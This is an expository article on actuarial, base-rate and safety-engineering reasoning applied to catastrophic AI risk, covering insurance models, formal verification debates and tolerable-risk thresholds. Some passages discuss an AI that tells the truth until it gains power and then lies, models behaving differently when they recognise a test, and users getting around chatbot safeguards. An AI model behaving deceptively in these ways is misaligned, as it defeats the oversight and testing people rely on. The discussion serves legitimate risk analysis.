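# Actuarial and base-rate reasoning about catastrophic technological risk

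## Background: how insurers reason about rare, large losses

Actuarial reasoning about catastrophe means estimating how often rare, severe losses happen and how large they are, calculating what it costs to cover them, and arranging for someone to pay. Insurers use it for hurricanes, earthquakes and industrial accidents, and safety engineers use similar methods for reactors and aircraft. Both professions accept that the loss can still happen. An insurer with policies in a coastal town, for example, assumes that a bad storm will eventually hit and tries to have enough money ready to pay the claims.

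When comparable past cases exist, actuaries start from a base rate, which is how often the event happened in those cases. Failures of advanced AI have a short history, and the worst ones that researchers worry about have never happened. Insurers and researchers are trying to apply actuarial tools to both kinds of failure anyway. Whether the tools fit depends on assumptions that are easiest to see in the cases actuaries built them for.

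### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Actuaries split a risk into frequency and severity. Frequency is how often an insured event occurs in a given period, usually a year. Severity is how much the event costs when it occurs. The Actuarial Community's *Aggregate Loss Models* (2021), a short course for students, describes fitting one model to the number of losses and another to their sizes, then combining the two.

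The simplest combination is the expected loss, which is the probability of each possible loss times its size, summed over all losses:

$$\text{Expected loss} = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

A house with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $300,000 fire and a 1-in-10 yearly chance of a $2,000 burst pipe has an expected loss of $3,000 plus $200, or $3,200 a year. This is an average over many years or many houses, and the owner will never lose exactly that amount in a single year. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from risks with few years and few similar cases to average over.

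For rare events, actuaries often use the return period, which is the reciprocal of the annual probability. The 100-year loss is the amount that a year's losses have a 1% chance of exceeding. Return periods are not a schedule, as Meiler, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global coastal wind hazard maps from the CHAZ tropical cyclone model*, though people tend to read them that way. A given century has about a 63% chance of containing at least one year in which losses exceed the 100-year amount, and it may contain three.

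To get from single events to a year's total, the standard starting point is the compound Poisson model. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating AI risks, write it as

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here *X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*, *N*(*t*) is the number of events by then, and each *Z* is the size of one event. The model assumes that events arrive independently at a steady average rate, λ per year, and that their sizes are independent draws from a single distribution, unaffected by how many events there are. The average and the variance (the usual measure of spread) then have short formulas, which Loss Data Analytics' *Aggregate Loss Guided Tutorials* derive for one period:

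$$E[X(t)] = \lambda t\,E[Z] \qquad \mathrm{Var}[X(t)] = \lambda t\,E[Z^2]$$

The square in the second formula does a lot of work. Ten losses a year of $10 million each, and one loss a decade of $1 billion, both average $100 million a year. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and gives the typical distance from the average, is about $32 million in the first case and $316 million in the second. (For some distributions of size even the average is infinite, and then neither formula helps.)

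### Ten thousand plants

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 chemical plants. Each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that costs $10 million, and an accident at one plant doesn't make accidents at the others more likely. The insurer expects 10 accidents a year, costing $100 million in total, with a standard deviation of about $32 million. In roughly 97 years out of 100, between 4 and 17 plants will have accidents, so the insurer can plan for its yearly losses.

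The owner of a single plant faces the same odds but cannot plan for the year's loss, which averages $10,000 but in any given year is either zero or $10 million. The standard deviation is about $316,000, some 32 times the expected loss. In the insurer's portfolio, the standard deviation per plant is about $3,200, a third of the expected loss. Pooling reduces the uncertainty per plant by a factor of 100, the square root of the number of plants (10,000), but does not prevent accidents.

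The risk changes if all 10,000 plants instead run the same control software, and a fault in it makes them fail together or not at all. Each plant still has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 million loss, and the insurer's expected loss is still $100 million a year. But in 999 years out of 1,000 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining one it owes $100 billion. The standard deviation is now $3.2 billion. Pooling achieves nothing, because all 10,000 policies cover the same risk. Worse, the insurer has about a 90% chance of going a century without a claim, and during that time its accounts will look better than those of the insurer with independent plants.

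Actual portfolios lie between the two cases, and even slight dependence can make total losses much more variable. If the correlation between any two plants is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises about tenfold, to roughly $318 million. Insurers use the term accumulation when many policyholders suffer losses from the same event. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) gives the example of an insurer for which 1,000 homes around Florida may be no problem, but 1,000 homes on the Miami coast may be more than it can bear.

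### Premium, loading and capital

An insurer that charged only the expected loss would go broke, because it also has to pay its staff and survive bad years. A premium therefore has three parts: the expected loss, a loading for expenses, and a loading for risk. The American Academy of Actuaries calculates these for imaginary Florida homes with $207,500 of building cover. In Monroe County, at the state's southern tip, the expected hurricane wind loss is $13.82 a year per $1,000 of cover. The risk loading is twice that, at $27.65, and expenses add $15.34, for a total premium of nearly $11,800 a year, about four times the expected loss. For tornadoes, the same method gives a risk loading of only half the expected loss, because tornado damage is smaller and more scattered than hurricane damage, which hits many homes at once.

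The risk loading pays for capital, the money that an insurer holds against a year much worse than average. Article 101 of the EU's Solvency II directive, as set out in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to absorb its unexpected losses over one year with 99.5% confidence. This means the insurer should survive any year less severe than a 1-in-200 year.

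In a 1-in-200 year, the independent plants have 19 accidents, which cost the insurer $190 million. Premiums already cover the expected $100 million, so the insurer needs about $90 million of capital. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, this adds only $900 per plant per year to the expected loss of $10,000.

For plants that fail together, the rule requires no capital for the joint failure taken alone, because its 0.1% probability is below the 0.5% cut-off. An insurer could therefore meet the standard and still be certain to collapse if the event occurred. Holding the full $100 billion would prevent this, but at the same 10% return it would cost around $1 million per plant per year, a hundred times the expected loss. No plant owner would pay that. Some insurers also use tail value at risk, the average loss across the worst 0.5% of years. Here it is $20 billion, so this measure does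 reflect the risk of joint failure.

Insurers pass part of such exposures to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers and can spread the risk worldwide. Reinsurers sell cover in layers, and the rarer layers cost more relative to their average payout. In the Academy's Florida portfolio, the standard deviation of hurricane losses in the layer between the 100-year and 250-year levels is 11.6 times the expected loss. In the layer between the 250-year and 500-year levels, it is 17.7 times the expected loss.

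The loading also depends on how much capital is available. Risk & Insurance's *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion* (2026) reports that US buyers of catastrophe reinsurance obtained price cuts of 15% to 25% in mid-2026, after adjustment for risk. Because prices can fall this much without a matching fall in the danger from hurricanes, the market price of catastrophe cover is rather imprecise evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

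### When the loss history is too short

All of this assumes that the frequency and severity of losses are known. Motor insurers can estimate both from millions of claims, but hurricane insurers have very little data. The American Academy of Actuaries mentions a 150-year record for Texas that contains no hurricane of Category 5, the strongest class, so an insurer that relied on that record alone would put the chance of one at zero.

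Before the 1990s, insurers estimated large losses with rules of thumb. One, according to The Actuary Magazine's *Cat Modeling*, was to double the largest loss on record. Hurricane Andrew, which made landfall south of Miami in August 1992, cost insurers about $15.5 billion. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) recounts that the industry's early guesses were in the mid-single-digit billions, while within hours of landfall a small modelling firm, Applied Insurance Research, used a computer simulation to estimate the loss at more than $13 billion. At least 11 insurers went insolvent, and those that survived bought catastrophe models.

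A catastrophe model replaces the missing history with simulated history. NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property*, a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, divides the work into four modules:

- Hazard: a large catalogue of simulated events, each with a strength, a path and a yearly probability.
- Exposure: what the insurer covers, where it stands and what it is worth.
- Vulnerability: how much damage a given wind speed does to a given kind of building.
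- Financial: who pays for the damage, after deductibles, policy limits and reinsurance.

The hazard module generates the new "history". Sparks and Toumi (2024) describe an open example in *The Imperial College Storm Model (IRIS) Dataset*. They start from 42 years of observations, which include 283 North Atlantic storms of hurricane strength. For each simulated year, the program draws a number of storms from a Poisson distribution with the observed average, picks that many real storm tracks at random and shifts them. It gives each storm a new peak wind speed, within the limit set by sea and air temperatures, and then simulates its decay over water and land. The 10,000 simulated years contain 67,506 North Atlantic storms.

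An insurer can then run its policies through every simulated year and rank the years by loss. The 100th worst of the 10,000 is the 100-year loss, and the tenth worst is the 1,000-year loss. These points form an exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. Karen Clark, the founder of Applied Insurance Research, sketches the curve for the United States in Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022). Clark estimates that hurricanes cost insurers $10 billion about one year in two, and $20 billion at least one year in five. The ten-year loss is $40 billion, and a $150 billion loss has about a 1% chance each year.

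The 10,000 simulated years are based on only 42 years of storms, extended with a good deal of physics. This extrapolation is reasonable because modellers know how wind loses strength over land and what it does to a roof. They can therefore simulate Andrew hitting farther north, in Miami itself, and estimate that the insured loss would exceed $200 billion. Insurance Journal reports that the major firms' estimates for a repeat of Andrew on its original track still range from $70 billion to $100 billion, even though the industry has studied that storm for decades.

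The method also needs a list of possible events. Carpenter and colleagues argue that no such list exists for advanced AI, because nobody has yet imagined many of the possible harms. They compare it with terrorism, where the US government asks insurers to estimate the losses from hypothetical attacks. One recent exercise specified a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, including the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. An insurer can estimate the severity of that loss from its exposure data without knowing how likely the attack is, but it also needs the frequency to calculate an expected loss.

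### Three sizes of catastrophe

Actuaries and AI researchers both speak of catastrophic losses, and they often mean very different things. Three sizes need separating.

An insurable catastrophe is one that private insurers can pay for and survive. Swiss Re Institute's *sigma No 1/2026* (2026) estimates insured losses from natural catastrophes at $148 billion in 2026 and $320 billion in a peak year. Peak years come about once a decade, according to Insurance Business' *2026's calm cat year is luck, not a trend*. About $800 billion of reinsurance capital worldwide backs those losses, a record figure that Jimenez-Sanchez (2026) takes from the broker Aon in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*. That is a generous upper limit on what reinsurance could pay for a catastrophe, since the same capital backs many other commitments.

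A societal-scale catastrophe goes beyond what private insurers can pay, but society could recover from it, and its direct damage need not be enormous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. A modern Hurricane Andrew might cost insurers the same $100 billion, and they would mostly cope. For societal-scale AI risks, Trout and colleagues look to other arrangements, including a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, and government backstops, which are promises to pay losses above what private insurers cover.

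An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Insurance cannot help, because no one would be left to file or pay a claim. The loss is irrecoverable, meaning that the party that bears it cannot continue or try again. Smaller parties often suffer irrecoverable losses. Hurricane Andrew, for example, put at least 11 insurers out of business in 1992, although Florida itself recovered.

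One objection to applying actuarial reasoning to extinction is that humanity has no pool over which to spread the loss. An insurer can accept a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster at each of 10,000 plants because income from the plants that have a good year covers the losses at the few that don't. A homeowner with only one house can pass the risk of fire to an insurer with a pool, but no one can take on the risk of extinction for humanity. Expected loss can still help in choosing between precautions, since halving the probability halves the expected loss with or without a pool. It is much less clear that expected loss can show which remaining probability is low enough to accept, or what would entitle anyone to run the risk at all when no pool can absorb the loss.

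## The argument that absolute safety cannot be had

Safety engineers rarely ask whether the remaining probability of a disaster is zero, because they assume it never is. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a complex system can fail.
2. Tests sample only some of the conditions the system will meet.
3. A mathematical proof of safety covers a model of the system and its surroundings, and the model may be wrong.
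4. So nobody can guarantee that the risk is zero.
5. Doing without the technology carries risk too.
6. So the question is how much risk to accept.

Few engineers would dispute any step of this argument when it is applied to bridges and aircraft, but researchers have contested most of the steps for advanced AI. Some who accept step 4 reject step 6.

### Failures that nobody listed

The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known case for step 1 in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He had studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and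 about half the core melted. Each fault was small, but nobody had foreseen that they would occur together.

Perrow blamed serious accidents in such plants on two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not intend and the operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone understands it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom disrupts the others. A system with both properties will occasionally have a serious accident however careful its staff are, which is why Perrow called such accidents "normal". Extra safeguards can increase the risk by adding complexity. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, metal plates added as a safety measure came loose, blocked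 the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

In the late 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked why some organisations with both properties fail so rarely. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, and called their subjects high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. The group also found constant training, overlapping duties and a habit of reporting small errors before they grew. They concluded that good organisation can make up for a good deal of complexity.

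The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long run of near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he had taken for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the order to take off to sound instead, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors until someone drove out and signalled them to stop. Sagan judged that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, partly because the organisations had hidden or misread their near misses and so learned little from them. The Berkeley group could fairly answer that the person in the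 car was the kind of human backup they had described.

Both sides accept step 1, but they disagree about whether alert people can catch the unlisted failures in time. Catching them requires time to react, staff who understand the system, and small errors to learn from. A very capable AI probably would not allow all three.

The best support for step 1 comes from aviation. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that accidents in modern aircraft trace back to safety requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard, and that none happened because engineers failed to check the aircraft's systems against those requirements. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger the flight-control software. Listing hazards is even harder for a general-purpose AI model, because its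 developer doesn't know where customers will use it.

### What tests leave out

OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to argue that testing alone cannot support a strong claim of safety.

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan makes the more sweeping argument that nobody can ever confirm that an AI is aligned, meaning that it behaves in line with human values. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with the rule "tell humans the truth until I gain power over them, then lie". An AI following either rule would give the same answers in every test before it gains power, so those tests can't show which rule it follows.

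As stated, this argument would also count against trusting bridges, since a bridge that obeys the usual laws until next January and then collapses would pass every inspection this year. People trust bridges because engineers have a theory of steel and concrete that gives no reason to expect a sudden change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, though not to zero. Nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks. There is also a specific reason to expect some of them to change, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. A sounder version of step 2 is that test results carry over to actual use only to the extent that the test resembles it, which is unusually hard to establish for AI.

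### What a proof covers

Several papers argue that formal verification is impossible for advanced AI. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification for every possible input, including those nobody has tried, so it seems to avoid the sampling problem.

Most of these arguments go back to the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem extends this to any question about what programs do whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Whether an AI ever produces a harmful output is such a question. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain why no general checker can answer it. If someone built one, someone else could write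 an AI that runs a copy of the checker on the AI's own code, then misbehaves if the checker calls it safe and behaves if the checker calls it unsafe. The checker would be wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every AI.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues (2016) apply the same reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They imagine a procedure that decides whether running a given program on given data will harm people. If a harmful act is added after the last step of a harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original stops. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem of deciding whether any given program stops, which Turing showed no procedure can do.

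*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) concludes that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. It also relies on the halting problem. The 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, adds an argument from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The preprint argues that a general AI and any system people built to control it would have to be at least that rich, so some of the AI's behaviour would always be unpredictable.

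All three arguments concern programs in general, but an engineer needs a proof about only one program and can choose a design that makes the proof easy. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks that nobody can control advanced AI, points out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs. Gödel's theorem also doesn't show that any particular safety property is unprovable. Melo and colleagues describe a design that avoids the problem, in which a filter checks each output of a model that always finishes its computation. If the filter rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default. Every output is therefore acceptable by the filter's standard, whatever happens inside the model. The hard part is writing a filter whose standard matches what people want.

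The theorems also don't strictly apply to physical computers, which have finite memory. In principle, someone could check a finite machine by trying every possibility. Melo and colleagues reply that an input of *L* bits has 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible values, which soon becomes too many to check as *L* grows, and that the checking would require a far larger computer than the one being tested. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) adds that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not fully general computers at finite precision, but agents that combine them with memory are. The theorems therefore apply better to agents than to models alone, but they don't rule out a proof about one well-chosen agent.

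Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, relies mainly on other kinds of argument. One is that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Yao argues for planning around the worst case because a capable AI with bad goals would search for it. That is a reasonable point about adversaries, but the theorem covers very little beyond perfect safety. Yao extends it to systems that may fail occasionally, but only if the permitted failure rate is below the smallest non-zero rate the system could have, which again amounts to demanding perfection. For a system with 100 yes-or-no inputs, with every combination equally likely, that smallest rate is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. The theorem therefore does not cover a tolerance of one in a billion, the figure Yao thinks society will require.

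Yao also claims that safe systems have measure zero, meaning that a random choice of settings would never produce one. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met a looser standard of safety. That share is small, but developers don't choose settings at random.

The impossibility results therefore give little support to step 3. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, wrote it in a fully general programming language and still proved, with enormous effort, that it meets its specification. The real support for step 3 is the more ordinary problem that such proofs describe an idealised chip. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, even though the proofs were valid.

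### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think this gap can be made small enough to justify a research programme. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. People could therefore use AI-written software without trusting the AI, by demanding a proof that the software meets a human specification and checking that proof with a short program they understand.

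Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that won't run anything without a proof of safety. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders its DNA from a laboratory and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require such a proof before acting, so the group would have to get past all three. This is an advantage against plans with several stages, provided that the safeguards don't share a flaw.

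Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general plan, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

They anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that the AI systems people fear most could carry out elaborate plans reliably, which would require a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets people inspect those assumptions. The second reply holds even for approaches that use ordinary testing instead of proofs.

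The guarantee is never absolute even on its own terms. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case: if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε at one in a million, the probability of remaining safe is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only about 37% over a million. The leading advocates of proof therefore accept step 4 of the argument and offer a bound on the risk.

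Critics doubt that the bound would be worth much. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission, and the proofs did not cover the rest. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be far harder. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world.

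Part of this criticism does not hold. As one commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out, proving that a synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be vague as long as it is right. For example, it might claim only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which may be all the proof requires. A monitor can also check for departures from the model and hand control to a simpler backup system. These replies work well for machines with clear physical limits, but much less well for an AI that talks to people, because nobody knows how to write even a vague but reliable model of how it might manipulate them.

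### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, the effort needed to prove code correct was a strong objection to the whole programme. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI's success rate at proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI also had to write the code, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean, where a computer checks every step of a proof.

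Tegmark's group was also applying the method to a whole product, the messaging app Signal. The objection that the method costs too much gets weaker as such work gets faster.

Even if proofs become easy to produce, someone must still write a correct specification. Programmers can say exactly what it means for a list to be sorted, but there is no agreed formal statement of "this system will not harm people". Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep writing the specifications, with AI helping them find gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby consider specification the weak point of guaranteed safe AI, which they say covers only three of the eight steps of safety engineering and leaves out hazard analysis and requirements validation. Aircraft makers already handle verification well with code reviews and tests, but they make mistakes in the requirements. Easier proofs would help AI more than aviation because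 developers understand so little of how a trained model works. But proving that a system meets its specification gives no protection against a hazard the specification omits.

### Two conclusions from the same premise

Step 4 still holds, but people draw opposite conclusions from it. Safety engineers infer that they must manage the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all safeguards are in place. Yampolskiy infers that nobody should build superintelligence. In the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), Yampolskiy argues that developers should not build such a system unless they can prove that they can control it. Since Yampolskiy also thinks that no such proof is possible, this amounts to a permanent ban.

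One argument for the ban is that small risks add up. Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would make an error about every 12 days. Yao counts each error as a catastrophe, a large assumption because most errors in most systems do little damage. The general point is sound if the risk stays constant. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction gives about a 63% chance over a thousand years. But if the risk begins at 1% a year and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. The argument therefore depends on whether safety improves fast enough to limit the accumulated risk, which we can't determine from the absence of a guarantee alone.

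Step 4 alone supports neither conclusion. If the lack of a guarantee were enough reason to forbid a technology, we would have to forbid aircraft and vaccines. If it were enough reason to manage every danger rather than forbid it, we would have to permit a machine with a 50% chance of killing everyone, as long as its owners managed the risk carefully. Both sides also need a claim about how low the residual risk can go and how bad a failure would be. Yampolskiy's position is strong if the risk of extinction stays at several per cent whatever developers do. It is much weaker if they can bring the risk down to one in a billion, or if the worst failure is one society could recover from.

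Step 5 also needs numbers. Avoiding a risk can kill people. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of September 2001 because they drove instead of flying. Doing without advanced AI might likewise deprive people of medical treatments that it would have discovered. But there are options between superintelligence and no AI at all. Yao lists limiting the capability of AI to a level that people can verify, and Tegmark proposes using powerful networks to write verified software without deploying the networks themselves. If narrower systems could deliver most of the benefits, the risk of doing without superintelligence would be fairly small, and step 5 would do little to justify building it.

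Aircraft engineers can supply the missing claims. They know roughly how many people a crash would kill, and they require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the lifetime of an aircraft type. They also have decades of flight records to compare with their calculations. No such records exist for superintelligence, so the dispute is largely about who must produce the evidence before anyone builds it.

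## How much risk is tolerable

Regulators give aircraft makers a maximum failure rate. Choosing that rate is separate from measuring the risk, because the choice depends on what people gain from flying and who is exposed to the danger.

The usual definition of tolerable risk comes from *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how it makes decisions. A risk is tolerable if society is willing to live with it for some benefit and is confident that it is worth taking and properly controlled. A risk can stop being tolerable, even at the same probability, if the benefit disappears or the controls lapse. A negligible risk is so small that nobody needs to do anything more about it. An accepted risk is one that people are running, whether or not they know about it or should tolerate it.

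In the late 1990s, the average person in Great Britain had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance per year of dying from a gas explosion, a gas fire or carbon monoxide. That risk is negligible by the standards of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). But some landlords were skipping simple safety checks, which left their tenants at greater risk. The tenants had accepted this risk only in the sense that they lived there. HSE did not consider it tolerable and took action to enforce the checks.

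### What people already put up with

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use people's behaviour to work out how much risk is tolerable. He assumed that society had already found a reasonable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so the death rates of established activities would show how much risk people were willing to accept. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those they didn't choose, such as electricity generation.

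The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in 1978 by directly asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought the current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived were only weakly related to the benefits. The level of risk they would tolerate also depended on how much they dreaded a risk and how well they thought people understood it.

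The survey's seventy-six civic-minded volunteers are not a representative sample of the American public. But the objection to Starr doesn't depend on the survey, since exposure to a risk doesn't show that people accept it if they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Likewise, the popularity of chatbots is poor evidence that their users would accept some chance of a catastrophe.

Some regulators have used Starr's method, but most appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

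### The British bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefit, except in unusual circumstances. Below 1 in a million, HSE calls the risk "broadly acceptable", meaning negligible. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

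Suppose an extra valve costs £1 million, lasts 20 years, and cuts the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people by 1 in 10,000. Over its life it prevents 0.1 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £200,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under ALARP the owner must install it anyway, unless a cost of five times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. If the risk is above the upper limit, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, requires companies to reduce it almost regardless of cost.

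The upper limits rarely matter in practice. Construction workers had a death rate of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000, far below the limit for workers. Most of the pressure on companies comes from ALARP and HSE's expectation that they follow established good practice regardless of their own risk estimates. This makes the scheme harder to apply to a new technology, for which good practice may not exist yet.

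The scheme also allows bans. In 1967 Britain prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because no safeguard seemed likely to control exposure in practice. Yampolskiy makes a similar case against superintelligence, but the British authorities could point to a known carcinogen and to safer alternatives.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk treats 50 separate deaths the same as one accident that kills 50. In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed a limit for reactors that took the size of an accident into account. Reactor designers had been guarding against the "maximum credible accident" and ignoring anything worse. Farmer objected that no sharp line separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He plotted the size of a radioactive release against its frequency and drew a sloping limit across the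 graph, so that larger releases had to be rarer.

Later versions, called FN curves, show how often accidents kill *N* or more people. HSE gives one point on such a curve, judging an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed the risk, and after some improvements ministers judged it just tolerable, so the limit rests on a political decision about one place.

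Extending that point to larger accidents means choosing a slope. If the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which keeps the average number of deaths the same. Dutch nuclear rules require it to be a hundred times rarer, because the regulator is especially averse to large accidents.

Countries tolerate very different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 a year, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion a year. The activities differ, but that alone can hardly justify a 100,000-fold difference in the limits.

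### Reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on the risks that people already face. Under these goals, which Johnson describes in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, a nuclear plant should add less than a thousandth to its neighbours' existing risk of death. For people within a mile, this means a yearly chance of early death from a reactor accident below 1 in 2 million, and for people within ten miles, a yearly risk of fatal cancer from the plant below 1 in 500,000.

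Calculating deaths requires a model of the weather and of how radiation spreads, so the NRC also set simpler goals. Damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000. None of these goals is binding, but estimates for American reactors are typically about ten times better than the goals.

Limits like these depend heavily on their units. If 400 reactors each only just met the core-damage goal, a core would be damaged every 25 years on average.

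In aviation, the probability of each failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, roughly a tenth of them due to faults in the aircraft's systems. That suggested a limit of one in 10 million per flight-hour for all such faults together. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided by 100. Yao's tolerance of one in a billion for AI applies to each decision, so it is a different standard.

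### The optimal dike

In February 1953 the North Sea broke through the Dutch dikes and killed more than 1,800 people. The mathematician David van Dantzig then calculated how high the dikes should be, and published the method in 1956. It finds the height at which the cost of building and the expected cost of future floods add up to the least:

$$C(X) = I_0 + kX + \frac{V p_0 e^{-\alpha X}}{\delta}$$

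Here *X* is the height added to the dike, *I*<sub>0</sub> the fixed cost of the work, and *k* the cost per extra metre. *V* is the loss from a flood and *p*<sub>0</sub> its current yearly probability, which falls exponentially at rate α as the dike rises. Dividing by the discount rate δ converts a yearly expected loss into a single present sum. The total is lowest when the last centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves, which gives

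$$X^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha p_0 V}{k\delta} \qquad p^* = \frac{k\delta}{\alpha V}$$

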